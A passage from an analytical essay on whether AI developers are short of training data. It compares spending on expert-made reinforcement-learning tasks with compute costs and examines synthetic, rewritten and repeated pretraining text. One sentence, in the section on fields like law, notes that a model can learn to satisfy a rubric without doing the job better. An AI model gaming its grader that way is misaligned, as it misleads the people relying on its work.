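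The same method gives a rough ratio for 2026, using DePue's $7 billion. OpenAI expected to spend up to $19 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Anthropic's total computing bill was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, as Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated. If two-thirds still went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, that part came to about $26 billion:

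| Year | Spending on data | Computing it is compared with | Data divided by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | Final runs only, $0.67 billion | 3.1 |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | OpenAI's R&D compute, $5 billion | 0.4 |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | R&D compute of all the developers compared, about $7 billion | 0.3 |
| 2026 | $7 billion | OpenAI's R&D compute, $19 billion | 0.4 |
| 2026 | $7 billion | OpenAI's and Anthropic's together, about $45 billion | 0.16 |

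With the broader measure, data goes from costing three times as much as computing to less than half as much. These ratios are probably too high, because they compare the whole industry's data purchases with a few developers' computing costs. But they leave out the developers' own data teams. If those teams cost as much as the outside suppliers, the last ratio would rise to about 0.3.

The totals are uncertain too. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, not the $870 million that other reports give, which would raise the ratio of data spending to OpenAI's R&D compute spending from 0.4 to 0.5. OpenAI's research computing may also cost more than the $19 billion it projected, since it later raised its expected cash burn for 2026 from $17 billion to $25 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. But no plausible correction makes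 data more expensive than R&D compute.

Spending on data grew more than threefold between 2024 and 2026, about as fast as OpenAI's R&D compute. If data were becoming the main limit, its share of spending should probably have risen. DePue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 requires spending with data suppliers to nearly double every year. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, so data's share would still fall unless compute spending grows more slowly.

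Zhu and Kang also say that labeling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. If total spending rose that much, it was only about $24 million in 2023, which is hard to believe of an industry whose best-known company was worth nearly $14 billion by early 2024. They attribute most of the increase to Mercor, whose annual revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. Mercor was too small to raise total spending 88-fold, so the figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates.

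Their two case studies have a similar problem. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with RL on roughly 140,000 problems. Zhu and Kang assume that people could have written these for $100 each, or $14 million in all, 28 times the computing cost. But MiniMax did not report paying that, and many of the problems may have come from existing collections. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute between October 2024 and September 2025, so even the assumed $14 million would be only a tenth of that.

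The other model, SkyRL-SQL, learned to write database queries from 600 examples. The computing for its training cost $360, while the examples would have cost $60,000 at the same assumed price. The $360 excludes the cost of training the existing model that the project started from.

These cases still show that the answer depends heavily on the type of task. Computing cost about $0.60 per example for SkyRL-SQL and $3.60 per problem for MiniMax-M1, while Mechanize forecast $2,400 for a long task in a realistic environment. When attempts are short, human work can easily cost more than the computing. As models work on longer tasks, each attempt needs more computing, and the experts' share of the cost falls unless the experts also put more work into each task.

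### Small bills and tight limits

Expert-made tasks, like public text, could be scarce even though developers spend relatively little on them. This would be true if developers had the money and chips to train on many more tasks but suppliers could not make good ones any faster.

Some of the interviews support this view. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while expanding was "the number one bottleneck". The founder said that experts were not that hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. Another founder said that only this difficulty kept the company from earning more. A researcher had trouble making sure that contractors wrote the tasks themselves rather than having a language model do it.

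Higher prices and more industry revenue may not produce more useful tasks, because a developer cannot always tell a good task from a bad one until it has spent computing power on it. Doubling the price may therefore attract careless suppliers as well as careful ones. One laboratory researcher complained that many environments were useless because suppliers had used AI to build faulty copies of websites.

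The best tasks also become harder to make as models improve. A developer that drops tasks once the success rate reaches 70% will keep needing new ones, and fewer people can write and check each harder set. Dzieza and Field report that Surge advertises winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, among its experts. The supply of such people would grow very little no matter how much developers paid.

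But the supply has grown quickly wherever developers have paid for it. Handshake's AI business grew from $5–10 million a year to nearly $1 billion in about twelve months. In late 2025 its chief executive said it had more demand than it could meet and was running out of desks. That was a shortage of staff and office space at one young company, whose sales have since multiplied. Part of the industry's growth may come from higher prices, but Mercor now claims more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

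Mercor's contractors could also write a large order of rubrics quickly. The company pays them more than $4 million a day. At $100 an hour, that buys 40,000 hours of work a day, enough to write 100,000 rubrics in 25 days if each takes ten hours. Mercor would then have to check them, which is the part the interviewees found difficult.

Mercor's rising gross margin suggests that experts are not getting scarcer. It rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% next year (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). If finding experts were the main difficulty, they should be able to demand a larger share of what customers pay, which would lower Mercor's margin. The increase fits better with a shortage of companies that can organize the work, although a change in what Mercor sells could also explain it.

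Anthropic's purchases suggest that it expects the supply of environments to grow. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and works with more than a dozen of them. They think it wants enough competitors to turn environments into a cheap, standard product. A developer that believed good environments would stay scarce could instead buy the best supplier or sign it to a long exclusive contract. Anthropic has some exclusive contracts, so it may be trying both approaches.

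The $1 billion that Anthropic has discussed spending would also buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, if the company already had the environments. On Mechanize's assumptions, a model would generate 160 million tokens while training on each task, or 160 trillion in all. A model with two trillion parameters would need about 6×10²⁶ operations just to generate them, more than Grok 4's whole training run. So if all the tasks were good, a developer spending at this rate would have trouble finding enough computing power to use them.

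The outcome therefore depends on what proportion of the tasks are useful. If the model learns from only one in ten and the developer can discard the rest early, the useful tasks would require only about 6×10²⁵ operations. There would then be no worthwhile use for most of the computing available for RL. No developer has published that proportion, and outsiders would learn more from it than from the industry's total sales.

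Demand also depends on how well models apply what they learn to other work. Scale's manager, Chetan Rane, told Kantrowitz there was proof of some generalization, but that it had "fundamental limitations". The United States has more than 800 occupations, according to Foody. If each needed 10,000 tasks at $1,000, the total would be $8 billion, about a year of spending at the present rate. If skills carried over well between occupations, developers would need far fewer tasks. Spending on human data has risen so far, but Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the 3.1 estimate, said in *Feeding the machine* that the need for it should fall as models improve if the developers are right about where AI is heading.

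### Manufactured tasks and fixed stocks of text

Developers can ease a shortage of tasks by paying people to make more, but they can't increase the amount of text written in the past. Tasks also lose their value faster, because they are of little use for training once a model can do them reliably, while a good book can help train successive generations of models.

However, a dollar spent on tasks can yield more training tokens than a dollar spent on text. In the Mechanize example, the model writes 160 million tokens while attempting one $1,000 task, so the human work costs about $6 per million tokens, less than the $13 benchmark for bulk text. The comparison is loose because most of those tokens come from failed attempts, and they teach the model something different from what a book does. But it shows that a modest amount of expert work can occupy a lot of hardware.

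Models can also help make tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method in which a language model installs working software and adds faults to it. For example, the model may rewrite a function with a subtle error or undo a past repair. Simple programs can also add faults by deleting a loop or swapping two branches of the code. The method keeps a fault only if it makes at least one existing test fail, so the software's own tests serve as the grader.

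DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks extracted from GitHub. Commissioning them at $1,000 each would have cost about $25 million. In programming, where tests already exist, a developer can therefore replace a good deal of expert work with computing.

Erdil and colleagues warn that automatically generated tasks are less varied and give the model weaker signals, which wastes computing power later. They have a commercial interest in this view because they sell hand-crafted tasks, but some buyers seem to agree. Kourabi and Patel found that developers still mainly used human-made data, including rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

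Suppliers increasingly combine expert work with automation. Snorkel has experts design the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the checking, the step that Barber and Denain's interviewees found hardest to expand. Alex Ratner, its chief executive, told Reuters that all useful data would need some human input for the foreseeable future, and would also need automated methods. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody, though he does not say how much of the model spending goes into making tasks. The more suppliers automate, the more they need chips to relieve a shortage of tasks.

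This substitution works poorly where nobody can write a reliable grader. Suppliers told Dzieza and Field that law was popular with developers but harder to verify than programming. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, said that RL relies on a single measure of success and works badly when several conflicting values matter. A developer with a larger budget can pay ten lawyers to write rubrics for a contract, but the lawyers may disagree about what good work is. In such fields, the model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the job better.

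Even a severe shortage of expert-made tasks would hold back only reinforcement learning in the fields that need them. A developer with enough text and chips could respond by training a larger base model, so the shortage could increase its demand for text.

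## What the use of synthetic and repeated text shows

A developer that wants a larger base model can also have a model write more text, or train on the same text several times. A developer short of text would do both. But machine-written text can be better training material than the average web page, so a developer with plenty of web pages may want it too.

### Rewrites, lessons and reused attempts

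In rewriting, a model restates an existing page in another form. Yu and Xiong (2026) give an example in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their rewriter turns a sentence about the Delphi method, which the US military developed in the 1950s and 1960s, into a question and answer about the method's origin. A faithful rewrite adds no facts, but the model being trained learns a fact better from several wordings. The rewriter can also remove stray menus and broken sentences.

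In its 2025 technical report, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, compared training on repeated text with training on rewritten text. A model trained on the same factual text ten times answered about 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly. A model trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered about 29% correctly.

Developers also have a stronger model write lessons, such as textbook passages, exercises and worked solutions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a large set of such lessons from Nvidia. Models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and from DeepSeek used good mathematics and science questions to write harder ones with step-by-step solutions. These lessons include intermediate steps that people seldom write down, and they pass on what the stronger model learned in training. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model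 to learn from, though it can give an existing model more time to work out its answers.

A third source of text is reinforcement learning. The developer keeps the model's high-scoring attempts and trains another model on them. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 successful reasoning samples this way while making R1, and fine-tuned its base model on them. These attempts carry the grader's verdict that their reasoning led to the right answer, which is information that no web page had.

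Rewriting existing pages mainly stretches a fixed stock of text, because every rewrite needs a source page. The supply of synthetic lessons and successful attempts at tasks depends more on good models, tasks and chips, and developers would want both even if the web had unlimited text.

The distinction is blurred in practice, because a model that rewrites a page can add information it learned elsewhere. When Yu and Xiong used an ordinary small model to turn pages into questions and answers, only 35% of the results were faithful to the page. After they trained it with reinforcement learning to stay close to the source, 96% were.

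### Disclosed token counts

Developers of open models publish the most about their training text. A dash marks a missing figure:

| Model | Total tokens | Synthetic text | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 15.6 trillion | – | – |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | About 10 trillion | 55%, including 15% rewritten web pages | Web 1.2, code 2.4, rewrites 5.2, other synthetic text 13.8 |
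| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | Trillions of tokens | – |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 15.5 trillion | Rewritten factual and mathematical text | At most two rewrites of each collection |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, 2026) | 17 trillion | About 40%, if the mix contains all of it once | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia, 2026) | 25 trillion | Includes sets on code, logic and economics | – |
| A German-English model (2026) | About 23 trillion | 35% of the code | Natural code 3, synthetic code 2, mathematics lessons 5 |

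The Nvidia total comes from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The last row comes from *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which lists each source's size, number of passes and share of the total. Dividing the 3.4 trillion tokens of code by their 14.6% share gives that total.

All of these runs used little text compared with the public stock. Even Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, equal 12% of Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of that stock. Synthetic text therefore became common among developers that could not have used up the web.

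Microsoft's choices for Phi-4 are the clearest example. Microsoft trained the model on its web text 1.2 times and on its lessons and other synthetic text almost 14 times. It used only 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of web text, less than 1% of the estimated stock, so it could easily have replaced some of the repetition with new pages. Microsoft evidently thought the model would learn more from a fourteenth pass over a good lesson than from a first pass over another web page.

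The repetition also suggests that good synthetic text was hard to make, since a developer that could generate equally good lessons at will would have little reason to repeat old ones. The German-English project repeated its mathematics lessons five times, but it took them from Nvidia's public set and may have lacked the resources to produce more.

Arcee used a lot of synthetic text to train Trinity Large and still had data left over. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages. DatologyAI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens, but Arcee trained the model on only 17 trillion. The project had limited time and computing, so it probably ran short of both before text.

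The model uses 13 billion parameters for each token, and Arcee trained it on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, far more than is compute-optimal. Arcee had enough text to overtrain this heavily and get a model that took little compute to run.

Synthetic text can also fill gaps in particular subjects. Nvidia made several synthetic datasets for law, one of the fields DePue considers short of public material. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that in one test with a smaller model, adding these datasets to pre-training raised the average score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. The gain suggests models had not learned all they could from existing legal text, though the synthetic data may also have resembled the test.

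The developers of the most capable closed models have made only general statements:

- At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had used earlier models, including o3, to write teaching material for it.
- In June 2025 Musk wrote that xAI would have its next Grok model rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct the errors and fill in what was missing, and then train again on the result.
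- Anthropic's model documentation lists data that the company generates internally, alongside web pages, purchased data and material from users who allow it.

None of them said what share of the training data was synthetic or how many passes they made over the data. Musk was announcing a plan, and xAI has not published evidence that it carried it out. He and Bubeck both spoke of improving the text, which a company might want to do however much text it had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets for several of their largest models.

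### Text that developers throw away

Developers discard most of the web before training. Li and colleagues built an open dataset called DCLM in 2024 from about 240 trillion tokens of crawled pages and kept about 4 trillion, or 1.7%. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 80% of those 4 trillion tokens were duplicates, and that removing them left 769 billion. These are research datasets, and the leading developers do not publish what their own filters remove.

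Some of the discarded text would do harm. The authors of the Delphi example tested this in an earlier project. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, took 72 billion tokens of web text that had already passed simple rules and kept the best tenth. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each, drawn from different selections. The score is an average over 22 tests, on which guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100:

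| Distinct training text | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best 7.2 billion tokens | 4 | 28.6 |
| Best 14.4 billion tokens | 2 | 27.1 |
| Best 7.2 billion tokens and 7.2 billion rewritten ones | 2 | 29.7 |

Doubling the amount of natural text made the model worse because the added pages were poorer. The model did better when trained four times on the best text than twice on the larger selection. A smaller model, with 400 million parameters, did about equally well on both selections, so the harm from weaker pages varies. Rewriting helped partly because it could make usable some pages that the filter had rejected.

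These results suggest that good text is scarce while poor text is plentiful. If 1.7% of the 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web passed a filter like DCLM's, about 8 trillion would remain. A compute-optimal training run the size of Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens, or five passes over the filtered text. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would need about 50 passes. By this estimate, the best web text began to run short at about the size of today's largest runs, which fits the partial shortage that GPT-4.5's developers described.

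However, the calculation probably exaggerates the shortage. Developers also have books, code and scientific papers. The best filter also depends on the size of the training run. Models learn less from each further pass over the same text, so at some point a developer should relax its filter and add the next-best pages instead of repeating the best ones again. Li and colleagues chose their filter for models far smaller than Grok 4.

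New web pages may also be less useful than old ones. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that more than half of newly published online articles were machine-written by January 2025. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used only pages from before 2023 in a rewriting experiment, to limit the amount of machine-written text.

Stanford HAI argues that developers now gain more from improving their data than from adding to it. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that it says matches Grok 4 on several tests with about one-ninetieth of the parameters. The example is weaker than it sounds, because an Olmo 3 model scored 78% to Grok 4's 93% on a mathematics competition that the survey charts, and because reinforcement learning affects such scores at least as much as the choice of web pages does.

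### How far repetition goes

Muennighoff and colleagues provided the standard answer in 2023, after training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Reading the same text up to four times was almost as good as reading new text, and after about 40 passes further repetition was nearly useless. They described the decline with a formula:

effective tokens = distinct tokens × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))]

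Effective tokens are the amount of new text that would have been as useful as the repeated text. R is a constant measured by experiment, and a larger R means repetition stays useful for longer. With unlimited passes, the number of effective tokens is at most 1 + R times the number of actual tokens in the text.

Muennighoff's team found an R of about 15. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to 500 smaller training runs on 0.5 to 2.6 billion distinct tokens, each read between one and 16 times. They got only 4.4 for ordinary models. They also tried sparse training, which holds a fixed share of the parameters at zero and keeps changing which ones. With half of them at zero, R rose to about 6.9. The three values give these multiples of the distinct text:

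| Passes | Muennighoff, R = 15.4 | Wu, ordinary model, R = 4.4 | Wu, half sparse, R = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 |

The studies report similar results for four passes, but their estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of three. That difference matters little for developers that repeat their text two or three times, but a lot for a training run in 2030 that has to repeat it 20 times. Villalobos and colleagues already included a gain from repetition in their estimate of the stock of text, so adding it to their estimate would count it twice.

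Sparse training is also weak evidence of whether a developer is short of text or chips. Wu and colleagues found that, with the best choice of sparsity, sparse training matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 8 to 10 times fewer operations. A developer short of chips would want that saving as much as one short of text, if its chips could skip the zeros efficiently.

Repetition can also do damage that the formula leaves out. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text. One remedy is stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million distinct tokens. Tuning the weight decay and other settings lowered its prediction error from 3.88 to 3.42.

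Their method for saving text, hiding words in a second reading, gave a much smaller gain on top of that, lowering the error of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, so it could matter more in a large run. Stronger weight decay needs almost no extra computing, so any developer that repeats text should use it.

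### Rewriting when text is limited

Rewriting can get more out of a small stock than repetition does. In their 2026 experiments, Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the text that the compute-optimal rule calls for. Their method, SynPro, works in rounds:

1. Train the model on the natural text and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving.
2. Use RL to adjust the rewriter. It earns a reward for good writing, for staying true to the source, and for producing text from which the current model can still learn.
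3. Generate new rewrites, add them to the training text and continue.

They compared the result with plain repetition by asking how much new natural text, read once, would give the same test scores:

| Model size | Distinct natural text | Repetition is worth | SynPro is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
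| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

Rewriting could make up for most of a fourfold shortage of text if a ratio of 3.4 held for the largest runs. But the ratio falls as models grow, and a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would use tens of millions of times as much computing as training the largest model in the table.

The two larger models even did slightly better than models trained on the same number of tokens of fresh web text. They may have made better use of the same facts, but two other things could also explain the result. The rewriter started from an existing model trained on far more text, so it could have added facts from that training, and the rewritten questions and answers resemble the tests. Yu and Xiong checked that the rewrites were faithful, which makes added facts less likely but doesn't address the resemblance to the tests.

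Two other experiments address the worry about outside knowledge by training the text generator mainly on the limited stock itself. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write one document when given a related one, for example a piece of code when given the paper it implements. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model for up to a trillion tokens, using only 50 billion distinct tokens of natural text. It beat a model trained on the same 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, and achieved a substantial part of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have given.

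Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text, using a stronger model only to provide 1,000 example rewrites. With natural text alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes. At every model size they tried, mixing in rewrites gave a lower error than the best run on natural text alone. The best share of rewrites in the training text rose from 13% with enough computing for three passes to 71% with enough for 24.

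On general question answering, however, the same model did better with natural text alone until it had enough computing power for more than six passes. Rewrites may also lose detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), they averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243.

Stanford HAI concludes that synthetic data is "still not replacing real data" in pre-training. It reports that mixing synthetic and natural text can speed up training five- to tenfold at scale, but that the final model is no better than one trained only on natural text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks.

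SynPro's results, obtained at a very small scale, are an exception to the claim about final quality. They do not contradict the broader conclusion, because all these methods still need natural text to start from. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise found that natural web text remained essential for common sense and varied language, even though the best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic.

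### What the cost of generated text reveals

A developer that spends computing on generating text must expect the text to be worth more than that computing. This would be good evidence of scarcity if generation were expensive, but it can be extremely cheap. Roberts and colleagues count four operations per parameter of the rewriter for each token, two to read the original and two to write the new version. If 5×10²⁸ FLOP cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example of a capped run, rewriting costs:

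| Size of rewriter | Cost per million tokens | Cost of 308 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | About $0.001 | $0.4 million |
| 100 billion | $0.08 | $25 million |
| 20 trillion, as large as the uncapped model | $16 | $4.9 billion |

The real costs would be several times higher if chips spent much of their time waiting for memory, as they often do when a model generates text. Even then, the two smaller rewriters would still cost far less than the $13 per million tokens that new text was worth in that example. Using one shows only that a developer values a rewritten page at more than a tiny fraction of a cent, which would be true whether or not it was short of text.

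Small rewriters seem good enough, at least for training small models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that making a rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters added almost nothing for most types of rewriting. Earlier work that Roberts and colleagues cite put the limit near 3 billion. With a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, Arcee's 8 trillion synthetic tokens would have taken about 7% as much computing as training Trinity Large, so even a developer with too few chips could produce them.

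Roberts's team also tested rewriting when text was plentiful and computing was the limit, and counted the computing used for rewriting as part of the budget. For predicting general text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP, where they expected it to level off. For mathematics and code, it rose to 100%, probably because the model that did the rewriting had been trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained.

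This finding gives developers a reason to pay for synthetic text even when they have enough natural text. The experiment had all the natural text it could use, yet the model trained on 32% rewrites had a lower error on general text, at 0.983 bits per byte, than one trained on natural text alone at the same budget, at 1.061. A synthetic share of 40% or 55%, as for Trinity Large and Phi-4, therefore does not by itself show a shortage, especially when much of the text concerns mathematics and code.

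The experiment tested models of only up to 22 billion parameters and used a single collection of natural text. When the team switched to DCLM, rewriting helped less. Developers with very good natural text may therefore gain little from rewrites until they begin to run out of it. If so, a large synthetic share would be stronger evidence of scarcity.

### Disclosures that would separate scarcity from quality

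The number of passes developers make over good natural text would be the most useful figure. Up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on new text, so a developer may repeat text for convenience. Ten or 20 passes over books and the best web pages would mean that the developer could not find more text of similar quality. In the two reports that give such figures, developers made no more than three passes over any natural source, and they repeated code the most.

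Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Apple, write that developers may train on the best documents up to 30 times and on poorer ones only once. They name no developer and give no source for this. If the leading companies do this, they are already short of the best text.

It would also help to know what the synthetic text replaced. If a developer drops natural pages that passed its filter to make room for generated ones, it has enough text and wants better text. Microsoft did something close to this with Phi-4. A developer is probably short of text if it uses every page that passes, relaxes the filter to admit more, and still fills a large part of the training run with rewrites.

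The size of the model that generates the text matters for the same reason. A company that used its largest model to rewrite ordinary web pages, and used about as much computing on this as on training, would clearly value additional text highly. Using that much computing to generate worked solutions or successful RL attempts would be weaker evidence of this, because such material is useful even to a company that still has the whole web left to train on.

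Developers could settle much of this by publishing how much a model's error falls in their own trials when they add a trillion tokens of new natural text, compared with a trillion tokens of rewritten text. They almost certainly run such tests before a large training run, but they have good reason to keep the results from competitors.
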